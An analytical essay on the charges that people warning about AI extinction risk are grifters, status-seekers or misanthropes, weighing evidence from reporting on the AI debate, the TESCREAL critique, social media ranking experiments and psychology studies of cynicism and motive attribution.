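The Meta figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). If Marcus's guess is about right, Meta planned to spend 125 times as much in a year as the people warning about AI risk had raised in total. Someone who mainly wanted to be rich would have done better to join the industry.

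It takes less money to give people status than to make them rich, though. Fifteen million dollars is trivial to Meta but can pay for many careers in a small field. Landau-Taylor says the policy groups offer activists "a stable career track", and a few people at the top gained real influence. In return for the 2017 grant, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2021 to help found Anthropic, and he gave up the seat because of the conflict of interest.

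Landau-Taylor goes further and suggests that slowing AI down makes sense for people who plan to take power personally and need more time. But it also makes sense for anyone who believes that safety research is behind and could catch up. His doubt that delay would help is an argument about policy and isn't evidence of the campaigners' motives.

### Early believers and people who quit

The rewards for working on AI risk came late. According to Landau-Taylor, the movement began as debates among academics and people on the internet. Shane Legg's 2008 thesis and Yudkowsky's early essays would have been odd ways to seek prestige, because most people who had heard of AI risk at the time thought it was silly.

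AI risk had become less obscure in the years before ChatGPT. Bostrom's bestseller appeared in 2014, Stephen Hawking publicly supported the cause, and by 2017 a funder was making grants of $30 million. By then, an ambitious graduate could have seen a career opportunity in the field. The defence that people who warned about AI risk had nothing to gain is therefore strong for those who were worried in 2008, weaker for those who joined around 2017, and no use for anyone who took up the subject after 2022.

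Some of the later critics have given up income. Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns. Resigning ends a salary and may forfeit shares, as Coxon's resignation did in September 2026. How much a resignation shows about someone's sincerity depends on the pay they give up and what they do next. A researcher who moves to a rival company has given up little, but the one who left partly to write poetry presumably earns less from it than from Anthropic.

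Giving up income is better evidence against the charge that AI warnings are a sales pitch than against the charge of status-seeking, because a person who resigns publicly may be trading money for fame. Less conspicuous acts are better evidence against status-seeking. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures on the AI employees' letter of July 2026. Being one name among 1,200 brings a signer little status, and the signers were asking to slow down the industry that pays them.

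### What the charge of misanthropy could mean

Critics who call people misanthropic for warning about AI risk may mean that those people dislike humans, underestimate how resilient humans are, or would be content for machines to replace us. These claims need different evidence, and critics often switch between them.

There is hardly any evidence that people who warn about AI risk dislike humanity. The 2023 statement on extinction called for preventing it, which people who disliked humans would be unlikely to want. Yudkowsky, tired of other groups borrowing the phrase "AI safety", proposed calling the cause "AI notkilleveryoneism". In January 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked experts how people could become more resilient in an age of AI. A researcher at the Mila laboratory in Montreal complained that the questions assumed humans would continue to exist, and answered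 that preventing extinction had to come first.

Gary Marcus made the complaint about resilience in a September 2026 post. He wrote that the warners are constantly "selling humanity short" and know nothing about how war works. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he had never seen a warner do this with any sophistication.

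That is a criticism of the warners' judgement, and a person can misjudge human toughness without any ill will. The usual reply concerns the opponent's strength. Landau-Taylor summarises the warners as arguing that a more intelligent species outcompetes a less intelligent one, as humans did the mastodons. A person can believe this without despising the less intelligent species. Marcus's point works better against predictions of extinction than against predictions of a permanent loss of control, because humanity could lose control permanently even if scattered survivors remained.

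### Who has defended replacing humanity

A few people have argued that machines should succeed us. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in a 2017 Bioethics paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through trial and reward, urged people in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, to prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not to fear it.

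In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. When Elon Musk objected, Page accused him of favouring his own species.

In that argument, Musk was the one who warned about AI and stood up for human beings. Sutton tells people not to be afraid. People who support replacement seem to be calm about AI more often than alarmed, as one would expect, since they have little reason to warn others about an outcome they welcome.

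Some people who warn about AI risk hope that humanity will eventually have descendants very unlike us, with enhanced or digital minds, but they object to an AI that kills everyone and then pursues some pointless goal. A reader who wants humans to stay more or less as they are could reasonably find that hope nearly as alien as the danger.

### The TESCREAL paper

In April 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday that developed this unease into a theory. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds and to settling space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Yudkowsky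 founded the rationalist community to improve people's reasoning.

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build human-level AI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement. They also argue that its members use "the language of 'safety'" to escape accountability. The historical link is real in places. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

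The charge of misanthropy is mainly about longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, argues that for longtermists the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of future people would never be born, which would matter much more than the deaths of eight billion living people. Someone who believed that might sacrifice living people for the sake of future ones.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the people the acronym covers have something in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Their similarities are easier to see from outside, just as a medieval peasant would notice how alike Republicans and Democrats are. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective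 altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. A digest of the paper by Globaia also cautions that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

Brennan's better objection is that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe within thirty years expect it to kill them, their friends and their children. They need no theory about trillions of unborn people to want to prevent that. So Torres and most people who warn about AI disagree about whether the danger is real, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan also points out that the large effective altruist funders spend money on people alive today as well as on the far future.

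Torres's harshest charge is that Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which would need enforcement too. Yudkowsky's proposal may be reckless, but he makes it because he expects everyone alive to die otherwise, so it is poor evidence that he places little value on living people.

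Andreessen, who calls AI risk a superstition and accused those who warn about it of belonging to a cult, also described himself on Twitter for a while as a "TESCREAList", according to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. If the label covers both him and the people he was mocking, it reveals little about why those people are worried.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

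People who build AI faced a similar charge in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026). In it, Madison Mills of Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company. She also cited an old presentation slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

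She describes the reasoning that once driverless cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it is hard to defend letting humans drive, and the same may go for medicine or preventing disasters. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. "People don't always think it's good", he added. "Some people do."

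Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Dario Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thought letting AI govern was "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program.

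Some of the remarks Mills had collected are consistent with this distinction. In February, Amodei had said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should be turned over to AI, which sounds like a reference to driving and surgery. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even where they decide worse than a machine. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the distinction. It describes a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. Amodei offered this as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

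Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Anthropic's CEO accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. He may be right, since Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic and the public is nervous. But Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price that day, so he too had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

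None of this amounts to wanting humans gone, but it is more serious than the usual charge against warners, because an irreversible handover would be a permanent loss of human control, one of the disasters they say they want to prevent. Employees who would welcome such a handover if it went well should explain to the public how it differs from that disaster. The evidence that these employees exist is a report from unnamed sources and a remark by an executive at a competitor. Amodei's own published words support a narrower complaint, that he has been vague about where doing a job ends and governing begins.

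Critics of individual warners seldom have even that much evidence. Andreessen infers the state of mind of AI researchers from California's history of cults and from a donor who was later convicted of fraud. Torres judges a whole movement by the thought experiments of a few philosophers. Both show that a person belongs to a group and that somebody in the group did or believed something bad, which is guilt by association. The charge of status-seeking is stronger against people whose jobs or reputations grew with the alarm, though even then it shows only that they had something to gain. The charge of misanthropy fits Shiller's argument, and perhaps Sutton's, but neither man is known for warning that AI will kill us. When the charge is made against a protester, almost the only evidence for it is whom the protester associates with.

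## The case that social media produces the cynicism

People keep calling protesters misanthropes, although hardly anyone has evidence for it. The social media explanation is that platforms reward posts for the reactions they get, whether or not they are fair. In its strongest form, the explanation holds that an accusation about someone's motives draws more reactions than a dry argument, so engagement ranking shows it to more people. The person who posted it sees the likes and writes another. Readers who see such posts every day come to believe that most people are this hostile and that this is the normal way to talk about AI.

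Psychologists and computer scientists have tested every step of this explanation, nearly always on American party politics. They have also altered people's feeds to see whether their attitudes changed, and those results fit the explanation much less well.

### Which posts people share

Some words, such as "hate", express both a moral judgement and an emotion. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, counted these words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, while words that were moral but not emotional made almost no difference. Fewer than a third of the tweets got any retweets, so the typical gain was small in absolute terms. Still, on these figures, a tweet accusing someone of lying for money has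 an advantage over one that questions a premise of his argument.

The advantage depends on the subject. In the tweets about climate change, negative moral-emotional words raised retweets by 31 percent and positive ones had no clear effect. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, positive words nearly doubled retweets and negative words cut them by 13 percent. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that each positive word in a tweet about COVID-19 research brought 7.5 percent more retweets, and that negative words made no clear difference. Posts about AI research may be more like tweets about COVID-19 research than like posts about guns.

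Mentioning political opponents seems to get a post shared more than emotional language does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, counting words that referred to the other party, including its politicians' names and labels such as "far-right". People shared posts about the other party about twice as often as posts about their own. Each word referring to the other party raised the odds of a share by 67 percent, nearly seven times the effect of moral-emotional language.

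Some of the most popular posts accused an opponent of dishonesty. One, from a Democrat in Congress, said Donald Trump had lied more than 3,000 times since taking office, and people shared it 29,737 times. Mentioning the other side also drew mockery. Each word referring to the other side nearly tripled the laughing reactions on liberal outlets' Facebook pages and multiplied them by about two and a half on conservative ones. People who write about "doomers" often want a laugh, so the mockery may matter as much as the anger.

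Counting words can't show why people share, though. Politicians may attack the other party mainly when something important has happened, and people might have shared the news anyway. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*. They analyzed 43,932 headlines and found that the effects of negativity and group labels add together. People also respond to expressions of loyalty to their own side, as Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, a study of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

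A larger difficulty is that if platforms reward strong feeling, they should reward warnings about AI as well as accusations. "AI will kill us all" is at least as emotional as "he has shares to sell", and Evan Hubinger's post in support of Jacob Coxon reached a huge audience. The reward for strong feeling therefore can't by itself explain why someone becomes cynical about AI risk instead of frightened by it.

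### What ranking adds

A user who follows angry people will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. To isolate the effect of Twitter's ranking, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

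The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents. A standard deviation measures how much tweets typically vary, and researchers usually consider 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues think their method helps explain why attempts to replicate the 2017 finding about moral-emotional words had mixed results, since the earlier work did not account for whom people followed.

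When the researchers asked Twitter users which tweets they would like to see, users rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm a little lower than the ones in time order, so the algorithm wasn't simply giving them what they wanted. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets the user had said they wanted, hostility fell, but almost all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. If people have the same preferences about AI posts, a platform that asked them what they liked would still show a critic of "doomers" plenty of posts calling doomers greedy.

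The study covers a little over two weeks, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It may also understate the effect. Users find many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, so even their time-ordered feeds partly reflect earlier ranking.

### What authors learn from likes

A study of political outrage gives some support to Andrew Ng's suggestion that praise makes people more alarmist. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise outraged tweets and used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger physically forced off a United Airlines plane. When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the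 user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next day they tweeted.

That is a small change, and it was even smaller in people who had been tweeting for a long time, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. A writer with a large following may get far more than double the usual likes. The data didn't show whether the likes caused the change, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants tried to collect likes, choosing thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the experiment where outraged tweets always got more likes, participants chose them increasingly often.

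Some participants first scrolled through a feed in which three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. They were much more likely to begin with an outraged tweet, and later likes had less effect on them. Similarly, a newcomer to a forum where everyone calls AI warnings a grift might start using the word on the first day, without any reward.

Ng's opponents can cite this study as easily as he can, because likes could also make critics of AI warnings harsher. The study measured what people wrote, not what they felt, and Brady and colleagues suggest that social media may cause the two to differ. So when someone posts that a safety researcher is a shill, that is imperfect evidence that they believe it.

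### How hostile readers think everyone is

For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people who had just tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In each of three studies, the readers' guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. They did not overestimate the writers' happiness. Readers who relied most on social media for political news tended to overestimate outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (2026), Carriere found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data, but the results held after he corrected it.

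The researchers also built two artificial feeds from these tweets, one of tweets that readers had badly misjudged and one of tweets they had judged fairly well. The writers of both sets had reported equal outrage. Among 600 participants, those who saw the misjudged tweets rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.8 out of 7, while those who saw the other feed rated it at 3.5. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the misjudged tweets also thought the network's members felt colder towards the other political side, at 16 degrees on a 100-degree scale, compared with 48 among those who saw the other feed.

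These differences are big partly because the researchers deliberately chose tweets for one feed that sounded angrier than the people who wrote them were. The experiments show that people judge a crowd by how its posts sound, but not how often an ordinary feed misleads anyone by that much.

Similarly, a person who reads the replies under a warning about AI could decide that nobody takes such warnings seriously. If people overestimate cynicism this way, some of the cynicism that needs explaining does not exist. The overestimate could still have consequences, because people who think everyone else is sneering may join in or keep their own worry to themselves.

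### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Two experiments on social media feeds found no sign that ranking makes people think worse of their political opponents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change what users saw during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users who were shown posts in time order spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw fewer uncivil posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that most of what Facebook users saw came from politically like-minded sources, and that showing them less from those sources had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes.

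The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that another of the Meta experiments reduced the number of reshared posts, again without changing attitudes. This is some evidence against the social media explanation, since resharing is one of the main ways accusations spread.

Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in people's X feeds for a week. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared users paid to stay on X's ranked feed with users paid to stay on its time-ordered one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook,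 Reddit and X. Some of these favoured compassionate or carefully reasoned posts, and one added reliable news.

| Experiment | People and period | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days in 2024 | Warmth towards the other party: up 2.1 degrees out of 100 with fewer hostile posts, down 2.5 with more | Likes, shares and time on X |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks in 2023 | Opinions on policy and news: 0.12 standard deviations to the right after a switch to the ranked feed | Party loyalty and dislike of the other party; no political attitude moved after a switch to time order |
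| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months in 2024 and 2025 | Gap in warmth between own party and other party: down 1.5 degrees | Empathy, news knowledge, well-being and beliefs about support for partisan violence |

Feeds can change how people feel about their opponents, but only slightly. The change was two degrees on a 100-degree scale, though Piccardi and colleagues calculate that this equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. People also felt angrier while reading the more hostile feed, but the researchers found no difference in anger afterwards.

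Two other results cast doubt on the idea that hostility holds people's attention. Political posts in Piccardi and colleagues' data got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. People spent about 19 seconds more per day on X under Stray and colleagues' gentler rankings, but slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit.

The finding about partisan violence matters for the last step in the chain. If people get an exaggerated idea of their opponents from the posts they see, six months of friendlier posts should have made those opponents seem less dangerous. The researchers detected no such change, but the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones.

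Gauthier and colleagues offer a reason why the Meta experiments found no effect. People who switched to X's ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later switched back. Removing the ranking later may therefore not undo its effects. This evidence comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the time-ordered feed, which is not X's default, so they may not be typical users.

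Participants who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Trump as unacceptable. The measure of that opinion included the belief that the investigations were an attempt to stop his campaign, which is a belief about prosecutors' motives. It also covered beliefs about the rule of law and democracy, so it can't show how much the belief about motives changed by itself. But the result suggests that a feed can affect how people explain what others do, even when it doesn't change their party loyalty.

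All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept writing for the usual ranking, so they could not test what would happen if outrage no longer brought authors more attention. *Counterfactual assessment* is one attempt to estimate the effects on a whole debate.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled how posts spread between users and found that time-ordered feeds consistently made the debate less segregated. The seven-week experiment on X found no change in individuals' partisanship or dislike of the other party. A model is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one shows how a feed's ranking could change a debate without changing any one participant much.

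### From party politics to AI

None of these researchers set out to study the AI debate, and none separated accusations about motives from other kinds of hostility. Their results would apply to AI only if calling someone a grifter attracted readers the way attacking a rival party does, and if readers saw the people who warn about AI as an opposing group. Someone who has never heard the word "doomer" has no side to defend in this debate, whereas most American partisans know which side they are on.

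The camps in the AI debate don't match the political parties, since both socialists and conservatives attacked the AI companies' motives in September 2026. But the small number of people who argue about AI every day may identify with their camp as strongly as Democrats and Republicans do with their parties, so the social media explanation is more plausible for them than for the general public.

People can behave this way outside party politics. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* looked at the debate about violent video games and found that people tried to discredit research online when it threatened a group they identified with. A programmer who is proud of building AI might react similarly to a warning about it.

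Studies of party politics may underestimate how much a feed can change opinions about AI, because party loyalty is hard to shift. Gauthier and colleagues expected views on current events to be more flexible, and those were the views that changed. Many people have only recently begun to think about whether AI could cause human extinction, so their opinions may also be easier to influence.

A direct test would need a large sample of replies to AI warnings. Researchers would label which replies attack the speaker's motives and which attack the argument, then compare how far each kind spreads when the same person writes both. To measure the effect on readers, they could borrow the design of *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment that showed about a million Facebook users the same post with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. The new experiment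 would use a warning about AI as the post, and could show one group a comment that disputes the evidence and another group a comment that calls the author a fraud.

### Older accusations and longer ones

People were accusing those who warn about AI of bad motives well before the viral posts of September 2026. This is only weak evidence against the social media explanation, because Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng made their accusations in 2023 and 2024, years after Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. The remark about Oppenheimer's guilt that Andreessen attributed to John von Neumann is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because von Neumann died decades before social media existed.

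Many of the most detailed accusations also appeared outside social media, in magazines, an academic journal and Andreessen's long essay. Writing thousands of words is an inefficient way to get likes. Magazines find many of their readers through social media, and Rathje and colleagues' sample included posts by news outlets, so editors have some of the same incentives as other people who post there. But those incentives affect an article's headline more than its argument.

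Social media seems to contribute most by stripping the qualifications from essays as people share them. Michael Serazio accused nobody of lying, and Ng admitted that individual motives are hard to guess. Someone who shares only a headline or a screenshot leaves this out, and "this may help them sell it" easily becomes "they made it up to sell it". The accusation did not start on social media, but it has become cruder there. The study of outrage and likes supports this part of the explanation, since it found that rewards change how people express themselves.

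There is also fairly good evidence that platforms spread existing accusations, but those accusations may not travel very far beyond people who already agree. The 2017 study by Brady and colleagues found that moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents. The difference was about 20 percent for gun control and 34 percent for climate change, but it was not clear for same-sex marriage. An accusation that spreads mainly among cynics can make them more confident or more abusive without creating many new cynics.

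To create cynicism, a platform would have to persuade people who had no view of the speaker's motives, or who merely doubted the argument, that the speaker was acting in bad faith. The best evidence that this could happen comes from users who switched to X's ranked feed, and their opinions moved only a little. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey covering many countries, found that the people who are hostile online are largely the same status-driven people who are hostile face to face. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causes, but it fits the idea that social media gives hostile people a bigger audience better than the idea that it makes them hostile.

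## The case that group conflict and habits of judging motives produce it

If social media mainly gives hostile people a bigger audience, their hostility must have another source. According to the group-conflict explanation, it comes from rivalry and ordinary habits of judging motives. On this view, the camps in the AI debate would accuse each other of bad motives even if social media did not exist and everyone who warned about AI had a spotless record.

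Psychologists have studied these habits in marriages, darts matches and wars. None of the studies below covered the AI debate, so applying their findings to it takes some guesswork.

### Expecting other people to be selfish

In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999), Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich studied married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players. Each participant divided up the responsibility for good and bad things done jointly with a partner, then guessed how the partner would divide it. Participants expected their partners to claim more of the credit than of the blame, but the partners were less self-serving than they expected.

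Naive cynicism was weaker in happy marriages and when the other person had no stake in the answer. In the AI debate, it would lead people to overestimate how much Dario Amodei's shares affect what he says, and to make this mistake less often about a professor or an ally. This makes it hard to tell apart from well-founded distrust, since both are directed mainly at people with something to sell. A naive cynic notices a real stake but exaggerates its influence. Kruger and Gilovich could measure the exaggeration by comparing each guess with the partner's actual answer, but nobody can check how much Amodei's shares influence him.

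Some discounting of self-interested claims is sensible, and people learn it young. *The Development of Cynicism* describes an experiment in which children from kindergarten to fourth grade heard stories whose characters made claims for or against their own interests. The older children doubted the self-interested claims and accepted those that went against the speaker's interests. By that rule, a chief executive who says his product might kill people should be unusually believable. The argument that such warnings are a sales pitch removes this advantage by making the admission look profitable, which may be why cynics work so hard to explain how fear could sell anything.

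Unjustified distrust is also hard to unlearn. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates. People find out when they have trusted a cheat, but not when they have refused to trust an honest person, because they never see what that person would have done. Similarly, a reader who dismisses a safety researcher as a fraud will probably never find out whether she meant what she said.

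### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

Disagreement gives people another reason to look for hidden motives. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people feel they see the world as it is. If someone with the same information disagrees, they suppose that something such as self-interest or pressure from friends must be distorting that person's view. When they check their own minds for bias, they find none and feel reassured. So a person who finds AI extinction obviously absurd will look for a bias in Geoffrey Hinton, and a person who finds the danger obvious will look for one in Steven Pinker.

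In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) measured how people explain their opponents' behaviour in real conflicts. They asked American partisans how much each party acted out of love for its own members (empathy, compassion and kindness) or out of hate for the other party (dislike, indifference and hatred). They asked Israelis and Palestinians similar questions about why each side supported attacks across the Gaza border.

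| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Opponents: love | Opponents: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups rated love a stronger motive than hate for their own side and the reverse for the other side, though Palestinians rated their own two motives almost equally. In another study, of 498 Israelis, those who blamed Palestinian violence more on hate were somewhat less willing to negotiate.

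The researchers then offered some of 331 American partisans money for judging the other party accurately. Unpaid participants rated their opponents' hate at 5.27 and their love at 3.89. Paid participants rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual order. People can apparently judge opponents more generously when accuracy is rewarded, but a columnist usually loses nothing by misjudging a campaigner's motives. Payment made no such difference in the trust game, however, so money does not reliably correct the bias.

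The result best fits the charge that people who warn about AI risk are misanthropic, since critics see something close to "indifference" and "hatred" in them. It fits the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch less well, because Waytz and colleagues did not ask about greed.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, studied two samples of 635 and 641 Americans. In both, participants who felt more threatened by the other party, for instance because they thought it held too many positions of power, judged its motives more harshly but judged their own party's motives no differently. Feeling threatened accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how people rated the other side. How attached people were to their own party did not change the link between threat and harsh judgement. If the AI debate works the same way, the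 harshest accusations should come more from people who fear they will lose most if the warnings succeed than from the most loyal members of a camp. The studies can't show whether feeling threatened causes harsh judgements or the reverse.

### Why cynicism looks clever

Cynics may also get some credit for seeming intelligent. For *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019), 195 Americans read about a cynic and an idealist and chose which of them should do various tasks. They gave the cynic 70 percent of the tasks that required intelligence, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6 percent of those that required social skill, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. When the researchers instead described the idealist as having "positive" views, the cynic's share of the intellectual tasks fell to 56 percent, so part of the effect probably arose because "idealistic" sounds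 naive.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht then checked whether cynics really are cleverer, using test results from about 200,000 people in 30 countries. On average, cynics did slightly worse at reading and arithmetic. The correlation was about -0.16, which is too weak to predict much about any one cynic.

If people bring the same belief to the AI debate, a commentator who calls a warning a sales pitch will look shrewder than one who takes it at face value. Looking gullible is embarrassing, especially for a journalist, so even writers who belong to no camp and have no money in AI would have a reason to be cynical.

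However, the study measured a general belief that people are selfish, and someone can trust her neighbours while distrusting Anthropic. One result also favours the evidence explanation. Better-educated and more skilled people were more cynical in countries with more corruption, while the least skilled were about equally cynical everywhere. Some people evidently adjust their cynicism to the conditions around them, so cynicism about AI companies could likewise be a response to how those companies behave.

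### The camps and what they have at stake

Having something to gain can make people think less well of others. In an experiment by Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), participants with a greater incentive to see bad intentions in others held less positive beliefs about them than people without that incentive. Those beliefs were not necessarily less accurate, since the people with nothing at stake may have been too generous. Every camp in the AI debate has some incentive to see bad intentions in the others.

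| Camp | What it could gain or lose | Bad motive it often sees in its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers of present harms | Attention, grants, and rules on bias and surveillance | Warners want to escape blame for existing products |
| Developers of open models | The freedom to publish models | Warners want licences that shut out competitors |
| Accelerationists and investors | Speed, and the value of AI start-ups | Warners want control, or belong to a cult |
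| Safety organisations | Donations, jobs and influence over policy | Sceptics are protecting salaries and shares |

Researchers who study AI's present harms have a grievance as well as an interest. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. When Hinton left the company in 2023, his fears made headlines around the world. He told CNN that the concerns of colleagues like Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. A remark like that may make people more cynical. In *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both?*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020) found that people who reported more disrespectful treatment were also more cynical in 28 of 29 countries. They propose that disrespect and cynicism reinforce each other, because cynics go on to treat people with disrespect.

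Developers of open models face a practical threat, because a law that held them responsible for whatever strangers later did with a model could end open publication. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a developer who publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can't do either. When Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun attacked talk of extinction in 2023, LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its Llama models away.

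Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some of them invest in it. Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), although Gebru and the people who warn about extinction regard each other as opponents. He added that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Safety organisations need donors who think the danger is serious. One such donor, Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021.

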